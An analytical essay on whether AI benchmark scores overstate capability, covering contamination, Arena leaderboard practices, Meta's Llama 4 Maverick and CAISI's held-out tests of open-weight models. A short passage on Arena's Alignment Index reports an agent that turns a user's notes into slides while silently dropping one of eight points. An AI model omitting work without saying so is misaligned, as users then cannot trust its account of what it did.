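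A program takes a passage from a paper, avoiding passages full of formulas and tables, and turns it into one of three kinds of multiple-choice question. The model has to put shuffled sentences back in order, choose the sentences that fill gaps, or pick the real continuation from four candidates. The test is easy to renew because no person writes the questions. Its results are also fairly stable. When Liang and colleagues generated it 32 times from the same papers, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B had a standard deviation of less than one point.

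They estimate overestimation with what they call a Rugged Score. For a public test with accuracy *P* and a private test in the same field with accuracy *V*, it is based on

2(*P* − *V*)/(*P* + *V*).

This is the difference between the two results divided by their average. A model that scores 80% on a public mathematics test and 60% on private questions from mathematics papers gets 0.29, and a model that scores 60% on both gets zero. The full score averages this over all such pairs and adds a similar term for tests that have no counterpart. A second Rugged Score measures how much a model's results vary between private tests in different fields. Liang and colleagues treat large variation as a sign of "biased overtraining", in which a developer concentrates on the fields that benchmarks cover and neglects the rest.

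The word "cheat" in their title is too strong for what the measure shows. Solving a mathematics problem and putting the sentences of a mathematics paper in order are different tasks, so a model could be better at the first without any unfair preparation. A positive Rugged Score therefore means little by itself. Comparing models on the same pair of tests is more informative, because a model with an unusually large gap stands out. Liang and colleagues warn that scores from different sets of tests and models are not directly comparable. Uneven results across fields can also arise naturally from training a model for particular work.

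Using new papers keeps the test's content out of training data, but developers can still train for its format. Once the first round is public, a developer can generate thousands of sentence-ordering questions from older papers and train on them. The Inflation Score is better designed in this respect because it compares the same model with and without the extra training. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) notes that a private test set prevents only one cause of inflated scores. Developers can also use the published sample of AA-Briefcase to train for that benchmark's format.

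### When practice is ordinary learning

Training on a benchmark's task type can also improve real capability. A student who works through past papers gets better at mathematics as well as at exams, and a developer that wants a model to repair programs should train it on repairing programs. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* argues that most of the improvement in mathematics came from collecting good training data. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math, for example, drew on up to a trillion tokens of mathematical text, some of it synthetic. Discounting every gain from targeted data would mean discounting nearly all the progress in coding and mathematics.

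Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues largely accept the objection. They compare training on the test task to athletes training at altitude, and do not regard it as malpractice. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. The organisers did not ban such training, and other athletes took it up. By the same reasoning, the researchers' correction gives every model the same preparation.

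Altitude training can also make a runner faster at sea level, but practice at choosing letters did not help models in the cloze format. This suggests that a gain from practice is real to the extent that it transfers to changed tasks of the same kind and to other kinds of task. The newer models led by 6.8 points on multiple-choice MMLU but by only 0.8 points on the same questions in the cloze format, so very little of their lead transferred.

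In a more encouraging case, Snowflake used reinforcement learning on software tasks to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The model's score rose from 47.4% to 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 25.0% to 38.3% on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Its odds of solving a task grew by similar factors, 2.1 on the first benchmark and 1.9 on the second, so almost all of the improvement carried over to different and harder repairs.

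Even so, part of what transferred may have been familiarity with the format. Snowflake gave no reward to any attempt that contained an invalid command, so training strongly favored correct tool use. That skill is useful for an agent and helps on any test with similar tools, but it is not the same as understanding code better. Both benchmarks also consist of repairs to existing programs, so the results do not show whether the model became better at designing new ones.

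Other developers have seen less transfer. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites work by Shibaev and colleagues in which training for one coding benchmark brought only limited gains on other evaluations. The difference may be due to the variety of the training tasks and the quality of their graders, though neither study settles this.

How far a gain has to transfer depends on what the tester wants to know. For a company that needs a model to fix Python bugs, gains on new Python bugs may be enough, while a claim about general capability requires gains on different kinds of tasks. Either way, the tester has to compare the model before and after training on both familiar and altered tasks. The MaxxBench replication tested K3.1 Pro but not K3, so it shows that K3.1 Pro does worse on altered tasks, but not how much of its improvement over K3 carries over to them.

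## Leaderboards based on human votes

Most of the benchmarks discussed so far have fixed tasks, which developers can memorise or practise for. On Arena, a website that university researchers launched in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any request, two models answer it anonymously, and the visitor votes for the better answer. New requests arrive constantly, so no developer can have the whole test in its training data. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that investors were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena's scores.

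### How votes become ratings

Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that estimates the strength of all the competitors together. Each model *i* gets a rating *R*ᵢ, and the probability that voters prefer it to model *j* is

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1/(1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400)).

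The rating formula is the one-parameter formula from item response theory, with a second model's rating in place of the task's difficulty. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of their comparisons, and one with a 400-point lead should win 91%.

Arena chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes. Suppose A beats B in 64% of their comparisons, and B beats C in 64% of theirs. A is then rated about 200 points above C and should beat it 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. This works only if a chain of comparisons connects all the models and the requests are similar in kind. If Tom beats Susan at chess and Susan beats Ronald at tennis, we can't infer whether Tom would beat Ronald at either game.

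Ratings also contain random error. For a model facing opponents of similar strength, the standard error is about 347/√*n* points after *n* votes. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena now requires, and 6.3 points after 3,000.

### Choosing the best of many variants

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names and see the results privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how developers used this option, in an audit of 243 public models from 42 developers that drew on about two million comparisons. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

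Arena's published data left out the private tests, so the researchers collected 5,864 more comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models which company had trained them. They identified 27 variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Another 16 Meta variants appeared on a separate leaderboard for questions about images. The method is approximate because a model can misidentify its developer.

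A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score gains an advantage even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured score depends partly on luck, and the highest of many is probably inflated by good luck. If the scores have a standard deviation of *s*, the best of 10 will on average be about 1.5*s* above the mean, and the best of 27 about 2*s* above it.

The size of the advantage therefore depends on *s*. If the variants are identical, *s* is only the random error, which is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes each. If voters really do like some variants more than others, *s* is larger. Singh and colleagues use a real spread of 20 points as an example, which makes *s* about 21 points with random error included.

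| Variants tested | Average advantage of the best | Identical variants | Variants with a real spread of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56*s* | 4 points | 12 points |
| 10 | 1.54*s* | 10 points | 32 points |
| 27 | 2.00*s* | 13 points | 42 points |
| 50 | 2.25*s* | 14 points | 47 points |

(Singh and colleagues' own figures are somewhat higher because they use *s*√(2 ln *N*) for *N* variants, which is an upper limit on the average.)

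LMArena disputed the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the table's figure for identical variants. It also objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. In that simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, which implies a spread of about 27.

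The operators also argued that any large gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. The arithmetic partly supports them, because with 27 variants and a real spread of 20 points, about 38 of the 42 points would reflect a real difference in what voters liked, and about four would be luck. But the variant that voters like best may be no better at mathematics or programming than the other 26. A developer that picks it can climb the leaderboard without making its models more capable in general.

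Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the error ranges overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise, but a developer that publishes only the higher score still benefits from that noise. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

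### Unequal shares of votes and data

Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models accounted for 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI's for 20.4%. They divided downloadable models by licence into 83 "open-weight" models, which together accounted for 29.7%, and 41 "open-source" models, which accounted for 8.9%. LMArena complained that the 8.9% figure understated the share of open models, which it put at 40.9%. The two groups of downloadable models together accounted for 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. Downloadable models made up about half of all the models, so a closed model received on average about 1.7 times as much data as a downloadable one.

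One reason is that Arena showed some models to visitors much more often than others. On their busiest days, one model from Google and one from OpenAI each appeared in about 34% of the comparisons the researchers collected, while the highest daily figure for any model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI was 3.4%. Each of these figures comes from only 100 to 175 comparisons, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. LMArena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

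Arena also removed downloadable models at a higher rate than closed ones. It officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing. The rate was 80% for closed models and 88% to 89% for the two groups of downloadable ones. A model that no longer appears keeps a rating based on older requests, while the mix of requests changes. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. If a model that is good at Russian was removed before this increase, its rating would not benefit from it. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the final order of all four.

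A smaller share of comparisons makes a model's rating less certain, but does not necessarily lower it. Having less training data may be a more lasting disadvantage. A developer that serves its own model to Arena sees every request the model receives. If another company hosts the model, as often happens with open weights, the developer could at that time ask Arena for only 20% of the data. Past requests are useful because some are sent again. Of the requests that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

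Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model with different shares of Arena data to estimate how much such data could help. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena's users. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was better than one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
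|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU stayed about the same. The researchers concluded that the gains were specific to Arena. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, so the result did not show what would happen with real voters. MMLU is also a poor test of whether the model became more helpful in conversation, because it only requires the model to pick a letter. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data prepare a model for Arena-style requests, but weaker evidence that the model learned nothing else useful.

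### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score that ranked second on the leaderboard. The score belonged to a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to suit human preferences. They published more than 2,000 of the version's comparisons and added the downloadable model to the site for separate testing.

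Singh and colleagues recorded an example of how a model's style might appeal to voters. They asked the anonymous models to give only their name and who had trained them. Most of Meta's variants replied with something like "Llama, trained by Meta." A variant called "spider" praised the question as refreshingly direct, promised "No fluff", and wrote a long paragraph about its training. The researchers do not identify "spider" as the version that Meta later advertised.

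Developers of closed models can also submit a special version to Arena, and outsiders would find it harder to detect. Meta had published Maverick's weights, so anyone could run the released model and compare its answers with those given there.

Private testing on Arena probably made Meta's open-weight models look better than a single entry would have, while the way Arena sampled and removed models gave closed developers more votes and more training data. Google and Amazon also tested many private variants, nearly all of them closed models. No one has estimated the combined effect on the gap between open-weight and closed models, and it could favor either group.

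### Changes to the rules

Arena has since fixed some of these problems. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced a public list of retired models in June 2025. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began giving less weight to comparisons involving models that appear often in July 2025, so that their frequency would not skew the ratings. Since September 2025, it has marked scores based on votes from anonymous testing as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after its release.

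Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* addresses the Maverick problem by requiring a developer that wants a score before its model is generally available to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

Singh and colleagues also asked Arena to publish the score of every private variant and to limit each developer to a fixed number, such as three at a time. Arena has done neither, and developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately. New votes after release gradually remove the part of the advantage that came from luck, but not the part that came from choosing the variant voters liked best. That second part is about 38 of the 42 points in the example with 27 variants.

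### Kimi K3's first place in front-end coding

Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place on Arena's leaderboard for front-end coding, which covers the parts of websites and apps that users see, on July 16, 2026, the day it launched. According to Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models*, K3 scored 1,679, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,618. Its predecessor had ranked 18th. In *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Ji and Pedone took the result as a hint that China was closing the capability gap with the United States faster than expected.

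The 48-point lead over Fable 5 means voters should prefer K3's work in about 57% of comparisons. The lead also depended on which votes Arena counted. Arena (2026) had listed Fable 5 at 1,654 on June 19, and on July 12 it recalculated Fable's score from July votes alone. K3's lead over the June score would have been 25 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 54%.

K3 had been public for only hours, so many of its votes had probably come from anonymous testing before the launch. But it kept its lead at first. Arena ranked K3 first in six of seven front-end categories in a July 24 post, reproduced by traeai. K3 had no lag on this leaderboard when it launched, but on Raschka's broader measure it was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights.

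In these comparisons, a voter might ask for a text editor with a dark mode. According to LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, each model plans the work, writes the files and produces a working app that the voter can try. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* notes that voters also see apps with errors, so a model that often produces broken pages should lose votes. The vote is a reasonable test of whether people like how an app looks and whether it works for a few minutes.

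Voting is a much poorer test of anything the voter doesn't check. An app may look excellent and still store passwords unsafely, lose data when two people use it at once, or have code that another programmer would struggle to change. The same problem affects written answers, because a visitor who asks about a medicine or a tax rule often doesn't know the answer and may choose the more confident or better-presented reply. Visitors also ask about some subjects much more than others. Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations that contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

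Arena can correct for some of these influences. If voters tend to prefer longer answers, it can add a term for length to the Bradley–Terry formula:

ln(odds that *i* wins) = (*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ)/174 + γ(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ),

where *x* is the length of each answer and γ is the strength of the preference, which Arena estimates from the votes. The rating then describes how a model would do against an opponent whose answers were equally long. In May 2026 Arena added similar terms for two other biases it had found in some of its comparisons. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company that had written the earlier part of the conversation.

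Such corrections work only for features that Arena can measure, and flattery and false confidence are harder to measure than length. Correcting for length can also go too far, since some answers are longer because they contain more useful information.

Arena has direct evidence that users miss failures. Its Alignment Index, which tracks problems such as unauthorised actions in longer tasks, used to rely on users' objections. In November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, which reproduces Arena's announcements, Arena began using AI models from several laboratories to review whole sessions. In one example, a user asks an agent to turn all of their notes into slides, and the agent includes seven of the eight points without mentioning the eighth. Measured failure rates were higher for most models under the new method, although the models' order stayed broadly the same.

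## What held-out tests show about open-weight models

When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, it reported results about level with those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, closed models that were about two months old. CAISI tested the same weights that month on nine benchmarks, two of them held out, and found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. Overfitting by open-weight developers, a common explanation for results like this, may well be part of the cause. Overfitting means that training raises scores on public tests more than it raises performance on new tasks of the same kind. But held-out tests usually also differ from public ones in difficulty, length and subject, and some closed models show the same drop.

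### DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks

CAISI built PortBench, one of the two held-out tests. The model receives a working command-line program and has to rewrite it in another programming language. Its score is the percentage of hidden test cases in which the new version behaves like the original. The other test is a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In each puzzle, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI tests, keeps these puzzles off the web. It calls them semi-private because a few outside companies may have seen them during testing.

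| Benchmark | Held out | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | No | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| PortBench | Yes | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Yes | 79% | 63% | 46% | not reported |
| FrontierScience | No | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | No | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | No | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |

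V4 Pro averaged 79.9% on the seven public benchmarks, only 1.4 points below Opus 4.6. On the two held-out benchmarks, it averaged 45%, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.6 and 78.5% for GPT-5.5. Differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance. CAISI later reported a standard error of 5.4 points for V4 Pro's PortBench score, which was 34 points below GPT-5.5's.

Some of the six months between the two estimates comes from DeepSeek's choice of which public benchmarks to report. CAISI names three benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported and on which V4 Pro did worse than the leading closed models. Two are the held-out tests, but the third, a set of hacking exercises, is public, so DeepSeek could have run it and published the result.

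### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and said its coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI judged it probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. GLM-5.2 had scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, but CAISI found that it scored 41.7% on PortBench, well below even the older Opus 4.6. Across all the tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, a lag of about six months.

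That is two months less than CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro, but the tests had changed. The July evaluation left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and so no longer covered abstract reasoning, which had counted for a fifth of the earlier result. PortBench was the only private capability test left. GLM-5.2 may have been closer to the frontier than V4 Pro, or the easier mix of tests may have made it look closer.

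An earlier evaluation found a gap even on public tests. In November 2025, CAISI ran Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on eight public benchmarks and called it the most capable Chinese model so far, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It roughly matched GPT-5 in some subjects, scoring 93.1% on a mathematics competition to GPT-5's 91.8%. But on SWE-bench Verified it scored 56.2%, against 63.0% for GPT-5 and 66.7% for Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months older. An evaluator that runs every model under the same conditions can therefore find weaknesses with public tests alone.

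### Public and private tests compared

In 2026, the team that runs WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks, looked for the same pattern across nine public and eight private benchmarks. The best open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Both gaps had been smallest when DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025 and had grown since.

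For most benchmarks, the team set a threshold at every five percentage points and measured the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open-weight model doing so. If a closed model first scored over 40% in January and an open-weight model did so in July, that gave one data point of six months. A pair of models that crossed several thresholds on the same benchmark counted once. The team excluded a threshold if an important model had no score on the benchmark and would probably have crossed the threshold earlier. Claude Opus 4.7 first judged which thresholds to exclude, and the researchers overruled it in some cases, always to keep a data point it had rejected. About 110 data points remained.

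The researchers list several biases, most of which would exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, private testers use hosts that sometimes run open-weight models badly. The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run, and closed models have more chances to be lucky because many benchmarks test more closed models than open-weight ones. OpenAI also had access to some of FrontierMath, a private set of very hard mathematics problems. If that helped its models cross the thresholds early, it made open-weight models look further behind.

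A bigger problem is that the public and private tests differ in other ways. The public group includes GSM8K, MMLU and other tests that the best models have nearly mastered, while the private group includes FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-2 and METR's measurements of long software tasks. Also, a single organisation ran each private test, whereas six of the nine public ones relied at least partly on scores that developers or other outsiders had submitted. Developers tend to report results from the set-up that works best, which could shorten the lag on public tests even if nobody had trained on the questions.

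The team also grouped the benchmarks by subject. Reasoning had the longest lag, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private, so the data can't show whether the longer lag was due to the subject or to the benchmarks being private.

### Saturated tests and different skills

A test's difficulty alone should not change how many months open-weight models appear to lag behind closed ones. If one number described a model's ability, and an open-weight model had the same ability as a closed model released eight months earlier, the two would match on easy tests and on hard ones. Both kinds of test would then show a lag of eight months.

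This rule can fail when a test is saturated. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on PUMaC 2024, a set of 55 school competition problems. Those scores would put the lag in mathematics at roughly zero whether or not V4 Pro had seen the questions.

The lag behind closed models can also vary because models have different strengths. Open-weight models might match last year's closed models at fixing small bugs long before they match them at rewriting a whole program, which requires keeping many decisions consistent over hours of work. Private tests made in 2026 tend to contain such long tasks. If open-weight models are further behind on long tasks, they will do worse on the private tests even if their developers never trained for the public ones.

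OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, is a useful check on the overfitting explanation. CAISI included it to compare costs, after ruling out American models that were much more expensive than V4 Pro or much worse on public benchmarks. The two models' similar scores on public tests are therefore unsurprising. But CAISI did not choose GPT-5.4 mini for its PortBench score, which was 41% to V4 Pro's 44%. If V4 Pro fell so far because it was overfitted to SWE-bench Verified, then GPT-5.4 mini must have been overfitted to about the same degree.

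That is possible, since OpenAI's own audit found that closed models had memorised fixes from that benchmark. SWE-bench Verified may also no longer separate models well, because many of its remaining unsolved tasks are faulty and most of the others are short repairs that a fairly weak model can manage. Models of very different ability can then all score between 73% and 81% on it, but spread out again on PortBench.

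The one-parameter formula from item response theory allows a rough test of whether PortBench is just a harder version of SWE-bench Verified. If it were, the ratio of two models' odds of success would be the same on both. The table below uses this rule to predict PortBench scores, first from GPT-5.5's results on the two tests and then from Claude Opus 4.8's.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | PortBench score predicted from GPT-5.5 | PortBench score predicted from Opus 4.8 |
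|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% | 72% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% | 70% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 69% | 38% |

Compared with GPT-5.5, both open-weight models look badly overfitted, and so does GPT-5.4 mini. Compared with Opus 4.8, none of them does. (The prediction is loose, because PortBench gives partial credit and the formula is meant for tasks that a model either solves or fails.)

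The two columns differ so much because the closed models differ. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and lost to it by 17 on PortBench. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's score rose from 79% to 87% on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, but stayed at about 60% on PortBench, which is private. PortBench's standard errors are around four points, so it could have missed a small gain. Even so, anyone who takes such a pattern as proof of overfitting in a Chinese open-weight model would have to conclude the same about Anthropic's models.

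### Comparing matched sets of questions

A better experiment would start with one large pool of new tasks. The testers would publish a random half and keep the rest secret, so that the two halves were equally hard on average and covered the same skills. A year later they would run open-weight and closed models on both. Write *P* for the public score and *H* for the hidden one. The extra overfitting of the open-weight models is

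(*P* − *H*) for open-weight models − (*P* − *H*) for closed models.

If an open-weight model scored 75% on the public half of a test and 60% on the hidden half, and a closed model scored 80% and 75%, the open-weight model's drop would be 10 points larger (15 − 5). Models that finished training before the public half came out would be a further check, since they should score about the same on both halves.

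ARC-AGI-2 comes fairly close to this design. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), people wrote all its tasks in the same format, and the public tasks exist partly to make that format known. The public and hidden evaluation sets are meant to be about equally difficult. ARC Prize published Kimi K3's results on all 120 public evaluation tasks. At its highest reasoning setting, K3 solved 68 of them, or 57%, and scored 60.4% on the semi-private set. On the older and easier ARC-AGI-1, K3's public and semi-private results were within about a point of each other.

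Moonshot's K3 did no worse on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles than on the public ones. With about 120 tasks in each set, the standard error of the difference is around six points, so a small amount of overfitting could have gone undetected. K3 may also have practised on thousands of similar puzzles, which would have raised both scores. But there is no sign that it had learned the public answers, and it was still well behind the leading closed models on both sets, so its weakness on ARC-AGI-2 appears to be a real gap in skill.

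### Kimi K3's strengths and weaknesses

K3 did well on some private tests and badly on others. It came second on AA-Briefcase, where its analysis was almost as good as Claude Fable 5's. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it also ranked first at its launch on AutomationBench-AA, another test of office work with private tasks. It did much worse in difficult mathematics. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored close to 90%.

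Moonshot's announcement would not have revealed K3's weakness in mathematics. Of the 35 benchmarks it listed, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and that none was a serious test of mathematics or pure reasoning. Moonshot could choose which benchmarks to advertise, but it can't have trained on the private FrontierMath problems.

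K3's lag also depends on which subjects are tested. scaling01 put it at about 1.5 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where agentic work and short coding tasks made up 58% of the weight. On a preliminary version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which included FrontierMath, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Both indexes mix public and private tests, so test privacy explains little of this difference. K3 was closer to the frontier on the tasks that carry the most weight in the first index.

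### Results since September 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro has results on two private tests of office work. The table shows them alongside its results on three tests that developers can run themselves. The figures are from IT之家, which published them when Moonshot released the weights.

| Test | Private test set | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | No | 94.2% | 93.9% |
| DeepSWE | No | 75.5% | 74.2% |
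| ProgramBench | No | 31.5% | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Yes | 73.3% | 69.5% |
| AA-Briefcase | Yes | 1678 (Elo) | 1803 (Elo) |

Test secrecy does not seem to be the main reason that open-weight models fall behind, because K3.1 Pro's worst result came on a public test. On ProgramBench, a set of large programming jobs, it scored less than half as much as Opus 5.5. Among the private tests, it led on AutomationBench-AA, and on AA-Briefcase it was slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 had a clear but not huge lead over K3.1 Pro on AA-Briefcase, which means that judges should prefer Opus 5.5's work about two times in three.

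Moonshot could have trained for AA-Briefcase's format, and business projects are an obvious target for any company that sells agents. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that open-weight models do well only on questions they have seen.

Surge AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, has newer tests of professional work, though it is unclear how much of their material developers could have seen. One of them, sudo L7, has 60 tasks that require an engineer's judgement about unfamiliar software. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page reports scores of 16.7% for K3.1 Pro, 31.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 50.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. K3 had scored 12.2%, so the upgrade to K3.1 Pro added less than five points, compared with 53 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. With only 60 tasks, even that rise may be due to chance. The upgrade made a larger difference on Surge AI's finance test, where it tripled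 K3's score from 5.5% to 17%. Claude Fable 5, which came out in June, scored 18.3% on that test, and Opus 5.5 led with 42.5%.

Several closed models do no better on sudo L7. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 both scored 16.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 12.2%. A few models from Anthropic and OpenAI lead all the others, open or closed.

Open-weight scores on the ARC-AGI tests have risen quickly, but so have the best closed ones. CAISI measured DeepSeek V4 Pro at 46% on ARC-AGI-2, and six months later, in October, V4.1 Flash scored 78.1%. The leading closed models scored between 91% and 96% by the autumn. V4.1 Flash's score is about the same as the one CAISI measured for GPT-5.5 in the spring, which suggests a lag of roughly six months on this test, although CAISI and ARC Prize combine the results of individual tasks differently. ARC Prize's *Results* table, with entries up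 to November 20, has no score for K3.1 Pro.

The newer ARC-AGI-3 tests models in small interactive worlds, like simple video games, without telling them the rules. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% in October. GPT-5.6 had scored 7.8% on July 9. If GPT-5.6 was the first closed model to beat DeepSeek's score, the lag was only 100 days. But GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved the test by September 2, with a score of 99.95%, so V4.1 Flash was 94 points behind despite the short lag.

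The harness explains part of that difference. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in a harness that also preserves its private reasoning between requests. A fair comparison would give an open-weight model the same help. Even in the standard harness, though, GPT-6 Astra scored more than ten times as high as V4.1 Flash. Grok 4.7, a closed model, scored only 10%, so closed weights don't guarantee a high score on this test either.

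### Checking a test that nobody can see

Outsiders have to trust the maker of a secret test about much of its quality. Researchers have found faulty tasks in public benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified because anyone could read the tasks. Only CAISI can notice if PortBench has hidden tests that reject correct programs, or unclear instructions that lower some models' scores more than others'. In May 2026 CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench, but its July report on GLM-5.2 still described the test in two sentences.

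CAISI is also in an awkward position to judge these models, because it belongs to the US Department of Commerce and most of the open-weight models it evaluates are Chinese. When CAISI published its first report on DeepSeek in 2025, NIST, the standards agency that houses it, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI therefore has to explain its methods and results in more detail than an evaluator with no stake in the outcome.

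CAISI's conditions could also unintentionally put some models at a disadvantage. On PortBench, each model had a budget of one million weighted tokens. Output counts in full, each distinct piece of input counts at 23%, and all input, including text the harness resends at every step, counts at a further 2%. A model that writes 400,000 tokens, reads 500,000 tokens of distinct input and receives 15 million input tokens in total would use 400,000 + 115,000 + 300,000 = 815,000 of its budget. A model that needed 700,000 tokens of output for the same work would run out before it finished. According to scaling01, K3 reasons less efficiently than leading American models. If so, a limit of this kind would penalise it.

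Whether such a limit is unfair depends on the purpose of the test. Efficiency is part of capability for a customer who pays by the token. But if the concern is misuse, the fixed budget could underestimate the model, because a determined user may spend more. CAISI could test this by doubling the budget and checking whether the gap on PortBench shrinks.

CAISI has good answers on several points. It committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results, so it could not pick the tests on which a Chinese model happened to do badly. It gave all the models the same budgets and the same simple harness. It ran the open-weight models itself to avoid the risk of a bad host, and it used Z.ai's own mathematics prompt for GLM-5.2. But CAISI made its commitment in private, so outsiders cannot check when it did so. Committing in advance also does not prevent an evaluator from choosing subjects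 in which its own country's models are strong.

CAISI's results don't look like propaganda, since some of them favour open-weight models. It found that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.8 on two of three mathematics tests. Organisations outside the government have also found large gaps on private tests of mathematics and abstract reasoning, so the broad finding does not rest on CAISI alone. The eight-month figure is less certain because it depends on which tests CAISI chose and how it weighted them.

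In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose a compromise in which a benchmark's content is kept secret and its design is published. The content is the questions, answers and scoring rules, while the design covers what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, works roughly like this. Its makers guard the questions but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

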